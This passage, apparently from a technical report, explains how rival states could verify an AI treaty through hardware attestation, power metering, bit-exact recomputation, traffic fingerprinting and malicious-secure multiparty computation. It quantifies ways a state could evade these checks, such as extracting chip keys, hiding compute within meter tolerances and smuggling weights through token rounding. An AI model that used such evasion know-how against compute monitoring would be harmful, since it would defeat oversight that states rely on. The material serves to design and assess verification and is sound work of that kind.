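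In the on-chip layer, State A's own chips "help verify their own compliance", as Baker and colleagues put it. The main feature is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can log the chip's work and sign the log with a private key, stored in the chip, that even the owner should be unable to read. A TEE signs its attestations with a similar key, as in the enclave pilots.

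Everything State B learns this way depends on the key staying inside the chip. If State A's engineers extract it, they can use an ordinary computer to sign a log of harmless work while the AI chip trains a forbidden model. The signature would be valid, so State B could not tell that the log was false.

A stolen key would also defeat some methods of locating chips. In one proposal, a chip signs replies to servers around the world, and the reply times limit how far it can be from each server. With the key, another device could reply in its place. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each chip a challenge every few seconds, so that State A would struggle to tamper with a chip without missing a challenge. This helps only if State A has not already copied the key.

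Unlike a cloud company, State A has no customers to lose by attacking its own chips, and it can practise on as many as it likes. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend the TEE features of its Hopper chips, including the H100 used in the pilots, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states and expect more secure ones to take at least two years to develop. Academic researchers have since published physical attacks on TEEs from several major chip makers.

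Large models run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips need protection too. In 2025 most AI hardware could not encrypt its fastest connections. According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA advertised its next generation, Blackwell, as capable of confidential computing (the industry's name for this kind of protection) across large clusters at close to normal speed. Encryption would stop someone from reading the traffic between chips, but State B would still rely on keys inside hardware that State A owns.

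The supplier has to be honest too. A manufacturer that sided with State A could keep copies of the keys or build in a way to switch off the logging, and one that sided with State B could build in a way to copy State A's weights. Neither state could rule this out by examining the finished chips. Harack and colleagues explain that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that every known way of imaging all of them destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that a second chip is identical to the one destroyed. Testing a random sample would help if State A had to alter many chips, but not if a single altered chip could compromise a whole cluster.

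Physical monitoring can reduce these risks. Baker and colleagues want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections to look for traces of interference and check that State A has not turned the feature off.

Another approach moves the security functions out of the AI chip. In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design, a separate secure processor monitors the AI chip, and an enclosure around both can destroy the chip if someone tries to open the enclosure. The processor can be much slower and simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier to secure. Harack and colleagues say inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips made with older, larger components. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that could confirm where chips are, and another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. State A and State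 B would each still have to make sure the other had not built a back door into the processor or enclosure, but they would have far less hardware to examine.

### What an electricity meter can show

A meter on the power cable does not require trusting the chip, because its readings do not pass through anything inside the machine. Every calculation uses energy, so the total energy used should limit how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculate how tight that limit is when State A tries to evade it. They explicitly assume that State A cannot falsify the meter's readings and that the computation it declared really ran.

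Suppose State A declares C_dec operations and secretly runs another C_cov. The machine then uses

E = r_dec C_dec + r_cov C_cov + E₀,

where r_dec and r_cov are the average energy per operation for declared and hidden work, and E₀ covers everything else, such as idle power. State B sees only E. State A can change r_dec in ways that the meter does not show, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the numbers themselves. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers.

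State A can therefore run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. State B has no grounds for an alarm as long as an honest but wasteful run could have used the same total. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the most that State A could hide is at most

β(h) = min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + b, (1 − h)γ],

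measured in multiples of that capacity. Here r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, r_cov is now the lowest energy per hidden operation, b allows for uncertainty about E₀, and γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these values on NVIDIA A100 chips. For declared work in a common 16-bit format, r_hi was 2.19 and r_lo 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Hidden work with 8-bit whole numbers needed as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and could run twice as fast, so γ is 2. The allowance b comes to about 0.26. State A does best with h = 0.42, where the two limits meet:

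0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

In the worst case, the meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do if it ran only declared work the whole time. The figure exceeds 100 percent because the hidden operations are faster. State A may not be able to reach all the extremes this assumes at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues compared an honest run with a cheating run that did the same declared work using numbers that took less energy to process, then spent the saved energy on hidden operations. Both runs used the same total energy, and the cheating run did hidden work equal to 41 percent of a machine's capacity.

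More information lowers the worst case. If State B repeats the declared work on its own hardware, measures the energy, and knows the clock speed of State A's chips, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Without the clock speed, it stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use that would reveal the speed. The worst case falls to 0.071 if the hidden work resembles either of two language-model calculations that they measured, and to 0.059 if State B can also rule out the low idle power of a cold chip. Reaching 0.071 requires an assumption about what State A wants to hide, which State B cannot enforce.

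All these figures hold only if the declared work ran. If State A declares a large job, never runs it and uses the energy for a forbidden one, the meter can show the expected total. Kimpson and colleagues leave this problem to other methods, but point out weaknesses in several. The operator controls the activity counters inside a chip, and cryptographic proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. With a "hollow" model, an operator can pass zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced an answer using little computation. A power meter is therefore useful only alongside a reliable check that the declared job ran.

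The laboratory experiments also used the energy counter inside each chip, not a meter on the cable. A cable meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty. State A would have reason for caution too, since Harack and colleagues warn that readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip is processing. The calculation by Kimpson and colleagues needs only the total energy, so State A could insist on a meter that reports nothing else.

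### Running the declared work again

State B can test a declaration by recomputation, picking part of the declared work at random and having a trusted machine run it again. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) designs this check for a covert adversary as Aumann and Lindell define it, one that complies only if it would probably be caught cheating.

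The same model can give slightly different numbers when it runs again. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

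AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions affects rounding, so an inspector who does not know the order has to accept small discrepancies. State A could use this tolerance to hide messages in a model's answers. It could also process undeclared requests together with declared ones and blame the differences on rounding.

Cankaya found that these differences are mostly predictable. On the tested NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results in every bit as long as the set-up stayed the same and the software avoided one type of operation, the atomic addition, in which numbers are added in whatever order they arrive. State A would have to record the following:

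- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among the chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step, known as the batch size

A verifier with this information can reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya wrote a program that does this on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. For one type of block in the small language model Qwen3-4B, its results exactly matched those of four NVIDIA chip types. For the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in a test on a text of 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

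State A could record a hash of a few numbers from late in the calculation instead of storing every intermediate number, because a change earlier in the calculation would almost always change those late numbers. The verifier would recalculate the hash and reject the record if even one bit differed.

Nor would the verifier have to repeat everything. If State A misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

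1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking a random sample of 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. If one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Sampling therefore works well against widespread misreporting but badly against a single forbidden request. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking for a large AI service.

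This method does not rely on State A's records being true. If State A reports a false software version, for example, differences in rounding usually reveal it. But some changes cannot be detected from the numbers. Batch-invariant software gives the same result for a request however many others run beside it, so if State A used it, undeclared requests would not affect the answers to declared ones. Cankaya notes that a treaty could require software whose results reveal the batch size.

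The program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most leading models are of this type. It covers only running finished models, not training them, where atomic additions are more common, although developers can avoid them.

State A also takes a risk, because the machine that repeats the work needs State A's weights and its users' requests, which State B could copy if it controlled the machine. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both states trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues propose that the states build and guard one together on neutral territory. Either state could still cheat without breaking the mathematics of recomputation. State A could tamper with the building so that false records pass, and State B could smuggle data out of it.

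### Recording everything that leaves the data centre

Recomputation shows that a declared calculation gives the declared result, but not that State A declared everything. Network cables offer a way to check for undeclared work, because such work is of little use to State A if the results cannot leave the building. Cables are also easier to inspect than chips. Scher and Thiergart favour a simple design that puts chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers, but not the much larger stream of data that many groups would need to exchange to train a model together. State B would not have to see any code, but it would have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable.

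*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a design that records all traffic through a gateway between the data centre and the outside world. The design is meant to avoid any processor that both states have to trust, since a hidden flaw in such a chip could serve either side. Harack and colleagues asked in 2025 whether two separate systems that neither side fully trusts could do this job. In response, the new design combines devices that State A relies on with devices that State B relies on, connected so that each state can check the other's.

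Data travels through a network in packets, each with a header for delivery information and a payload for the content. When one of State A's models answers a user, the answer passes through the gateway as follows:

1. **Joint random numbers.** Before any traffic arrives, a device from each state draws random bits and commits to them. Both then reveal their bits and combine them with XOR, so that 1011 from State A and 0110 from State B give 1101. Neither can choose the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's bits.
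2. **Cleaning the header.** A device called an active warden overwrites those parts of the header that a sender can normally fill in freely, such as a connection's starting number. It uses the joint random numbers and sets unused space to zero. State A can no longer hide messages there.
3. **Fixing the timing.** The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
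4. **Hashing the content.** A processor that State B relies on calculates hashes of the payloads. Only the hashes go to State B, along a separate optical fibre, while the answer itself goes to the user.
5. **Checking the hashes.** An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives State A a copy of everything on that fibre. State A calculates the same hashes and confirms that nothing else went to State B. It also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case State B's processor tries to send secrets through the gaps. Another splitter lets State B's processor confirm that this device did not alter the hashes.
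6. **Challenging a record.** State A stores the full traffic. Later, State B picks some of the hashes, and State A has to deliver the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the work without showing State B the data.

A splitter needs no software. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent State A from using its copy to interfere with State B's signal. If State A delivers different data in the last step, the hash will not match. State A can refuse to deliver any data, but State B will see the refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

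This design is much closer to malicious security than a chip that signs its own log. But State B still relies on data having no other way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring to others and mention radio signals, power lines and heat as possible ways to send data past the gateway. The gateway also does not stop hidden computing, so State A could run a long calculation whose result is only a few bits.

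State A can also hide data in the answers themselves. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits. In a data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a model of one terabyte in under three days. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day. The estimate assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and that State A controls every answer. Bit-exact recomputation could close most of this gap, so the two designs need each other: the gateway fixes what left the building, and recomputation shows whether the declared work produced it.

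For State A, the remaining risk is the facility that receives its data. Cankaya and colleagues cite a design that repeats the work under confidential computing, which would bring back the reliance on chip makers and hardware keys that their gateway avoids. They also mention repeating the work on untrusted chips and using similar network taps to control everything that leaves the chips.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits per second, far below the 100 billion of a typical data-centre connection. Other groups have built wardens that reach data-centre speeds, but those designs assume that one party trusts the device. A demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

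The table compares the designs, with State A as the prover and State B as the verifier.

| Design | What has to be trustworthy | Behaviour assumed of State A | Behaviour assumed of State B | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation or TEE | The chip, its maker and its secret key | Does not attack its own chips or obtain their keys | Has not had a back door built into the chips | On sale, but Hopper chips are not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks |
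| Separate secure processor (FlexHEG) | The processor and its enclosure | Does not defeat the enclosure | Has not built in a back door | Proposed design |
| Power monitoring (Kimpson and colleagues) | The meter | Really runs the declared work and does not tamper with the meter | Does not take readings detailed enough to leak data | Measured on A100 chips with their internal counters |
| Bit-exact recomputation (Cankaya) | The machine that repeats the work | May lie, but has to supply complete records and avoid atomic additions | Does not copy weights or requests from that machine | Exact match on four NVIDIA chip types, without training |
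| Traffic fingerprinting (Cankaya and colleagues) | Physical monitoring of the building, and the facility that repeats the work | May deviate at the gateway, but has no other way to send data out | May deviate at the gateway, but cannot take data from the facility | Software simulation only |

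## How is a semi-honest protocol made secure against deviation?

In the gateway design for data-centre traffic, State A and State B check each other's devices. Cryptographers can build similar checks into the MPC protocol itself, so a state that changes a message will almost certainly be caught before the other accepts a wrong answer. Some of these checks require a third party, and none confirms that State A has entered the model it plans to deploy.

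### Proving every message

The oldest method works for any semi-honest protocol. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), introduced the semi-honest party under the name "passive adversary". Their example was someone who doesn't want to falsify an election but does want to find out who voted for whom. They then described how to force a malicious party to behave like a passive one. Cryptographers call their method the GMW compiler, because it translates a semi-honest protocol into a maliciously secure one:

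1. Each state commits to its input. State A commits to its weights and State B to its questions.
2. The states choose their random numbers jointly. State A commits to a random string, and State B sends another string openly. State A must then use the XOR of the two, which State B cannot work out because it never sees State A's string. They repeat this with the roles reversed.
3. The states run the semi-honest protocol. With every message, the sender gives a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from its committed input, its random string and the messages it has received.
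4. If a proof fails, the other state stops the run.

This prevents State A from flipping its share of the verdict. The commitments and earlier messages fix that share at 1, so to send 0, State A would have to prove a false statement.

The joint random numbers are necessary because a state could otherwise cheat while proving only true statements. For example, the oblivious transfer in the 1987 paper relies on a function that anyone can compute but only the sender can reverse. The receiver draws two random numbers, applies the function to the first, and sends the result with the unchanged second number. The sender reverses the function on both and uses the results to mask its two messages. The receiver can unmask one message because reversing the first value gives the number it originally drew. It cannot reverse the function on the second number, so the other message stays hidden.

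A cheating receiver applies the function to both numbers and can then unmask both messages. If it could choose its own random numbers, it could claim to have drawn the second result at random, and its proof would be valid. With a jointly chosen random string, it has to use a number for which it doesn't know how to reverse the function.

If more than half of the parties are honest, the GMW compiler can finish a run after a party quits. At the start, each party shares its input so that a majority can reconstruct it. In a group of three, State A would be unlikely to accept this, because State B and State C could together reconstruct its weights at any time. Two states get only security with abort, according to *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's summary of the result.

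The GMW compiler suits two rivals in principle, but it is too slow for a large model. As Heath (2025) explains in *Malicious Security and the GMW Compiler*, if the original protocol uses encryption, the sender has to prove that it encrypted the data correctly. Under the compiler, garbled circuits also lose their constant number of rounds, their main advantage over long distances. *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round* traces this problem to the joint choice of random numbers and aims to solve it.

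### Tags that expose a changed number

Faster protocols attach a tag to each secret number instead of proving every step. In the multiplication with Beaver triples, State A published a false share, which changed the opened value d from 88 to 98 without State B noticing. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) presented a protocol, now known as SPDZ, that exposes such a change.

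The tag of a number is the number multiplied by a secret key. Suppose the key is 17. Then 88 × 17 = 1,496, which is 82 on the clock with 101 positions, so the tag of 88 is 82. The states hold the key and the tag only in shares, so neither state knows the key or the tag.

| Value | State A holds | State B holds | Total on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 60 | 58 | 17 |
| d | 91 | 98 | 88 |
| Tag of d | 30 | 52 | 82 |

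After opening d, each state multiplies the opened value by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. If nobody has cheated, the two results add up to zero:

State A: 30 − 88 × 60 = −5,250, which is 2 on the clock

State B: 52 − 88 × 58 = −5,052, which is 99 on the clock

2 + 99 = 101, which is 0 on the clock.

If State A's false share has turned d into 98, the results no longer cancel:

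State A: 30 − 98 × 60 = −5,850, which is 8 on the clock

State B: 52 − 98 × 58 = −5,632, which is 24 on the clock

8 + 24 = 32.

The correct tag for 98 is 50, because 98 × 17 = 1,666, which is 50 on the clock. To pass the check, State A would have to shift its share of the tag by 50 − 82 = −32, which is 69 on the clock. This is 10 times the key, since 10 × 17 = 170, which is also 69 on the clock. State A knows it changed d by 10 but doesn't know the key, so it has to guess the shift. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different shift, so a guess succeeds one time in 101.

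State A could avoid guessing if it saw State B's result first. It would see 24 and answer 77, which brings the total to 101. Both states therefore commit to their results before revealing them.

Damgård and colleagues describe a "chicken and egg" problem with the key. Nobody can check a tag without the key, but anyone who knows it can forge tags. In their protocol, the states postpone the checks until the end, commit to their shares of the tags and only then reveal the key. The check in the example, which Feng and Yang describe, never reveals the key, so the states can reuse the key.

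The states can calculate with tagged numbers because 17x + 17y = 17(x + y). When they add two numbers, they also add their shares of the tags. To multiply, they use the formula c + db + ea + de. Because d and e are public, each state can calculate its share of the product's tag on its own. They check every number they open, including the verdict, so State A cannot flip its share at the end either.

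The tags also avoid a leak that can occur with other checks. In the earlier two-position clock example, a check raised the alarm only if the secret number y was 1, so the alarm revealed y. With tags, the false d fails the check whatever y is.

A state might well accept a one-in-101 chance of success if the prize were large enough, so real systems use much larger clocks. Damgård and colleagues tested theirs with a 64-bit prime, which makes a blind guess succeed less than once in a billion billion attempts. Calculations on single bits are more wasteful, because even one bit needs a long tag. MiniMAC, a family of protocols in Feng and Yang's survey, reduces this waste by putting one tag on a whole batch of bits.

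The states can also check many opened numbers at once. They first open all of them, then jointly draw a random multiplier for each and check only the weighted sum. Suppose State A changed one number by 10 and another by −10. These errors would cancel in a plain sum, but multipliers of 3 and 8 would turn them into 30 and −80. State A has to choose its errors before it knows the multipliers.

### Preparing the triples without a dealer

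Tags show whether somebody has changed a number, but a Beaver triple (a, b, c) might be wrong from the start. If c is not the product of a and b, every multiplication that uses the triple gives a wrong result, even though all the tags are valid.

The states prepare the triples before they know the inputs. Damgård and colleagues first imagine a trusted dealer who supplies the triples, then replace the dealer with a protocol that uses homomorphic encryption. State A and State B would therefore not have to agree on a neutral dealer, which FuseFSS would require. A cheating state can still introduce an error into a triple while preparing it.

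To find such errors, the states "sacrifice" a second triple. Suppose State A has turned the triple (20, 30, 95) into (20, 30, 99), so that the last number is off by 4. The second triple has the same middle number, and State A has made its last number wrong by 12. The states now draw a random number r together and combine the triples so that all the correct parts cancel. The remainder is

r × 4 − 12,

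which is zero only if r is 3. State A therefore escapes one time in 101, or far less often on a larger clock. The check reveals how the first numbers of the two triples are related, so the states throw the second triple away and use only the first.

Authenticated shares suit two rival states well because they guard against deviation by either one without needing a third party. A cheating state can still stop the run, and the 2012 protocol does not identify the cheater, so State B would have no proof to show a third country.

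### Why powers of two need extra care

The clock in the example has 101 positions because 101 is prime. Abspoel, Cramer and Escudero point out that ordinary processors calculate modulo powers of two, such as 2³² or 2⁶⁴. Programmers would like MPC to do the same, but the tags described above are not safe on a clock whose number of positions is a power of two.

Suppose the clock has 16 positions and State A changes a number by 8. The tag then has to change by 8 times the key. If the key is even, that is a multiple of 16, so the tag doesn't have to change at all. State A can leave its share of the tag alone and avoid detection half the time. A larger clock does not help, because on a clock with 2⁶⁴ positions State A can change the number by 2⁶³ and avoid detection just as often.

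*SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem by having the states calculate on a larger clock than the numbers need. For 4-bit numbers, they could add 40 bits, which gives a clock with 2⁴⁴ positions, and draw a key below 2⁴⁰. A change of 8 still requires the tag to change by 8 times the key, but that product is now different for every possible key, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

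Damgård, Escudero and colleagues explain in *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings* that the tags protect only the original lower bits. A cheater might change the extra bits unnoticed, but those bits are not part of the answer.

### Checking garbled circuits

The state that garbles a circuit can encrypt a different circuit from the one agreed. One defence is cut-and-choose, in which State A, the garbler, prepares many garbled versions of the agreed circuit. State B picks some at random, and State A reveals how it made them so that State B can confirm they are correct. State B then evaluates the others. In the marble example, Bob likewise checks nine pairs of buckets and uses the tenth.

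Suppose State A prepares 40 circuits and State B tosses a coin for each to decide whether to open or evaluate it. State A can make State B accept a false answer only if all the opened circuits are correct and all the evaluated ones are wrong. To do this, State A would have to guess all 40 coin tosses, and its chance of doing so is about one in a trillion. Feng and Yang also give one circuit for each halving of the cheater's chance in a single run. If the states want to run the same test on many models, they need fewer circuits per run.

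This calculation assumes that State B gets the right answer as long as one of the evaluated circuits is correct. State B cannot safely stop when the answers differ, because State A could build one circuit that gives a different answer only when a certain bit of a question is 1, and would learn the bit by seeing whether State B stops.

Protocols that need only 40 circuits therefore include a penalty. If two circuits give conflicting answers, State B can recover State A's whole input and calculate the right answer itself. In a private evaluation this input is the model's weights, so a mistake in State A's own software could also expose them. The protocol must also ensure that State A uses the same weights in every circuit.

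Another version of cut-and-choose works on individual gates. State A garbles a large number of them, State B opens some at random, and the states join the rest into a circuit that still works if a few gates are faulty. This can require fewer extra gates when the circuit is large.

Both forms of cut-and-choose waste the circuits or gates that State B opens. In 2017 Wang, Ranellucci and Katz published authenticated garbling, in which the states build a single garbled circuit together. Feng and Yang judged that it clearly outperformed both forms.

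The states draw a random mask bit for every wire in the circuit and hold it in shares with tags. As State B works through the circuit, it sees the XOR of each wire's real bit and its mask. For instance, if the real bit and the mask are both 1, State B sees 0. Neither state knows the masks inside the circuit, so State A cannot tell which row of a gate's table belongs to which real bits.

Each row also depends on shares from both states. When State B unlocks a row, it checks the tag on State A's share. If State A has rewritten the last gate so that every row leads to "yes", the tag will almost certainly be wrong and State B will stop.

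State A could still corrupt one row of a table and watch whether State B stops. In an ordinary garbled circuit, this could reveal a bit of State B's questions. State A learns less under authenticated garbling, because it finds out only which masked bits State B saw, and these look random to State A. Authenticated garbling therefore suits rival states, since it protects the tester's questions as well as the verdict.

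### Cheaper checks with a third state

If State C joins and at most one of the three states cheats, the checks become much simpler. In the earlier example, which splits 20 into the pieces 50, 30 and 41, State A might hold 50 and 30, State B 30 and 41, and State C 50 and 41. To read the number, State A needs 41, which both other states hold. If State B sends 44, State A sees that it does not match State C's copy and stops. The states don't need tags, because each can compare two copies of the piece it lacks. To reduce traffic, State C can send a hash of its copies instead of the copies.

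The states can add numbers without exchanging messages, so only multiplications need a further check. Suitable semi-honest protocols keep the numbers secret even from a state that cheats, but that state can still add an error to a product.

Feng and Yang trace how the overhead of checking the products fell. In 2018 Chida and others had the parties carry out the calculation twice, the second time on numbers multiplied by a secret random number. To avoid detection, a cheater that adds an error to one result would have to add that error times the secret number to the other, without knowing the secret number. Running the calculation twice doubles the communication.

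Later methods check all the products together at the end. In a method that Goyal and Song published in 2020, the parties start with N claims of the form xᵢyᵢ = zᵢ, where they hold all the numbers in shares. They draw a random number r and combine the claims into one:

x₁y₁ + r x₂y₂ + … + rᴺ⁻¹ x_N y_N = z₁ + r z₂ + … + rᴺ⁻¹ z_N.

If any of the original claims is false, the two sides are equal for at most N − 1 values of r, which is a tiny fraction of all values if the clock is large enough.

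The parties cut the long sum on the left in half and calculate the total of each half. They then use another random number to merge the two halves into a new claim half as long. After 20 halvings, a claim about a million products has shrunk to a claim about one, which they check directly.

The extra communication is small because, with an honest majority, a sum of products takes no more communication than a single product. Each party multiplies and adds its own shares locally, and the parties exchange messages only about the total. Each halving therefore takes only a few messages. A million products need 20 halvings and a billion need 30, so the extra communication per product becomes negligible in a large calculation.

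In 2019 Boneh and others achieved a similar saving with short zero-knowledge proofs. Each party proves that it calculated its messages correctly. The other parties jointly hold the data that the proof is about, so they can check the proof together without any of them seeing all the data. The proof's length grows with the square root of the number of multiplications, so 100 times as many multiplications need a proof only 10 times as long.

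State A and State B cannot use these methods without a third party. If that party, State C, secretly sided with State A, the two could read State B's questions and make a false verdict pass the check. Feng and Yang note that an honest majority becomes more believable as the number of parties grows. This is less reassuring for states than for unrelated companies, because three allied states in a group of five already form a majority.

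### Designs that protect against only one side

Some designs for private AI save effort by assuming that only one of the two parties might deviate. Xu and colleagues explain that MUSE, SIMC and SIMC 2.0 protect only against a client that deviates, because a reputable organisation usually runs the server.

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the server may deviate but the client is semi-honest. The paper's reason is that a company could save money by running a worse model than it advertises, or could steal its clients' data while still returning answers that seem correct.

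A one-sided design has less overhead because the trusted party can do the checking. In Conan, the client alone holds the key for the tags, and only the server's shares need tags. The client also garbles the circuits, because an ordinary garbled circuit is already safe against a malicious evaluator. In SIMC, the server holds the key and garbles the circuits instead.

The server in Conan commits to its model before answering any private queries. It then proves in zero knowledge that this model reaches a stated accuracy on a test set the client has chosen. State A would have to see the test questions to produce such a proof, so State B would have to save its 200 secret questions for the private queries that follow.

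If the two states used Conan, State B could garble a different circuit and steal part of State A's weights. If they used SIMC, State A could falsify the verdict. Running one protocol after the other would not protect against both attacks, because State B could still steal weights during the Conan run.

### Designs with a trusted helper

Helper-assisted designs add a helper, a third party that follows the protocol and does not collude with anyone. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Asterisk, an earlier system of this kind. The protocol tolerates deviation by all but one of the main parties. The helper has no input and receives no output, but it speeds up the protocol by preparing the random masks and other material for the calculation.

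The helper also prevents one party from getting the result and keeping it from the others. It waits until the tags have passed the check before releasing the mask that hides the answer. This would stop State A from reading an unwelcome verdict and cutting the connection before State B received it.

However, the helper knows every mask, like the dealer in FuseFSS, so it could expose State A's weights by colluding with State B. The states also rely on the helper to prepare the material correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company providing the service could be the helper if it has no input of its own. The states would need a government or international body that they both trust to follow the protocol and keep the masks secret.

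The table shows who may deviate in each type of design, assuming that at most one party does so and nobody colludes.

| Design | State A, as the model's owner | State B, as the tester | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMC and SIMC 2.0 | Must follow the protocol | May deviate | None |
| Conan | May deviate | Must follow the protocol | None |
| Helper-assisted | May deviate | May deviate | Must follow the protocol |
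| Honest majority of three | May deviate | May deviate | May deviate |
| Authenticated shares or authenticated garbling | May deviate | May deviate | None |

If State A and State B could agree on State C as a helper, they would be safer making it a full member of an honest-majority protocol. The participants would be the same, but the protocol would also protect against deviation by State C, and State C alone would not hold the masks to every number. If State A and State B cannot agree on any third party, they have to use authenticated shares or authenticated garbling and accept that either side can stop the run.

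## What does the upgrade cost?

Authenticated shares would let State A and State B run a test without relying on each other to follow the protocol, but the checks take time and data. Published comparisons often combine the overhead of moving from an ordinary test to a semi-honest MPC protocol with that of moving from semi-honest to malicious security. In the available measurements, the move to semi-honest MPC makes a test hundreds of times slower. Malicious security then slows it by another factor of about two to four, but mostly in designs where a third party helps.

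### From an ordinary test to semi-honest MPC

Rajore and colleagues timed several ways of running the same test on their TRUCE platform, using Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta published in 2023. For the MPC runs, they rented two machines, each with one NVIDIA H100 chip, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The ordinary and TEE runs needed only one machine.

| Way of running the test | Time per text | Data moved for 5,153 texts |
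|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run by a trusted third party | 0.053 s | 25.5 GB |
| TEE | 0.054 s | 25.5 GB |
| Semi-honest MPC with EzPC | 12.27 s | 198,997 GB |

The times are averages over ten texts of 100 tokens each, so the totals for all 5,153 texts are calculations. MPC took about 230 times as long as the ordinary run. At that speed, all 5,153 texts would take 17.6 hours with MPC, compared with 4.6 minutes for an ordinary run. The two machines would exchange about 199 terabytes, or 38.6 gigabytes per 100-token text.

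The ratio of 230 for Llama2-7B is the lowest of the four in the experiment. The others are about 600 for VGG16 (an image-recognition network), 960 for BERT-base (a small language model) and 1,460 for Airavata (a Hindi language model). Airavata took almost exactly as long as Llama2-7B under MPC, but its ordinary run was six times faster. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the speed of the ordinary run, so the time per text is a better guide to how long a test would take.

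The timed runs used Sigma, a system from the EzPC family that relies on function secret sharing, the technique behind FuseFSS. This technique saves many rounds of messages, but a dealer has to make and deliver fresh keys for every non-linear step of every run, and even the 12.27-second figure does not include that work.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of these keys as 17.1 gigabytes for one run of BERT-base on 128 tokens and 256 gigabytes for one run of Llama2-7B. The TRUCE link could not deliver 256 gigabytes in 12 seconds, so the TRUCE figures must exclude the keys. Delivering them at 24 gigabits per second would add 85 seconds per text. The keys for all 5,153 texts would total about 1,300 terabytes and take five days to send.

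A treaty test would not have to wait for this delivery, since the dealer can prepare the keys months before either state chooses its inputs. The dealer could ship them on about 44 disks of 30 terabytes each, but anyone who copied both states' disks in transit would know every mask.

MPC was slow at first but has improved quickly. In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters. According to Zhou and colleagues, it took about five minutes per token, even with three semi-honest parties. They add that most evaluations of cryptographic inference still stop at models the size of BERT (roughly 110 million parameters in its base version).

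MPC can also change the score. Ordinary AI software uses floating-point numbers, which adjust their precision to the size of each value. MPC systems usually work with whole numbers of a fixed length and approximate the harder functions. *Mosformer* reports that BERT-base answered 90.6 percent of the questions in one language test correctly when run normally, 90.2 percent under MPC, and 89.1 percent under MPC with a setting that shortens some numbers to save time.

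A drop of 1.5 percentage points would be three questions on State B's 200-question test. A model that normally scores 61 could score 58 and pass by falling below the limit of 60, even though nobody cheated. The two states would have to agree on the exact arithmetic before the test, and could try it on a public model to see how much the scores shift.

### Adding malicious security with three parties

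Mosformer provides the best evidence on the second cost, because Cheng and colleagues measured the same system with and without its checks. Three servers share all the data, and at most one of them may cheat. Each server had a 16-core processor, and the local network carried one gigabit per second. BERT-base processed 128 tokens and GPT2-base processed 64. The preparation phase happens before the parties enter their inputs, and the main phase after.

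| Model and phase | Semi-honest | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, preparation | 323 s | 548 s | 1.7 |
| BERT-base, main phase | 20.1 s | 59.5 s | 3.0 |
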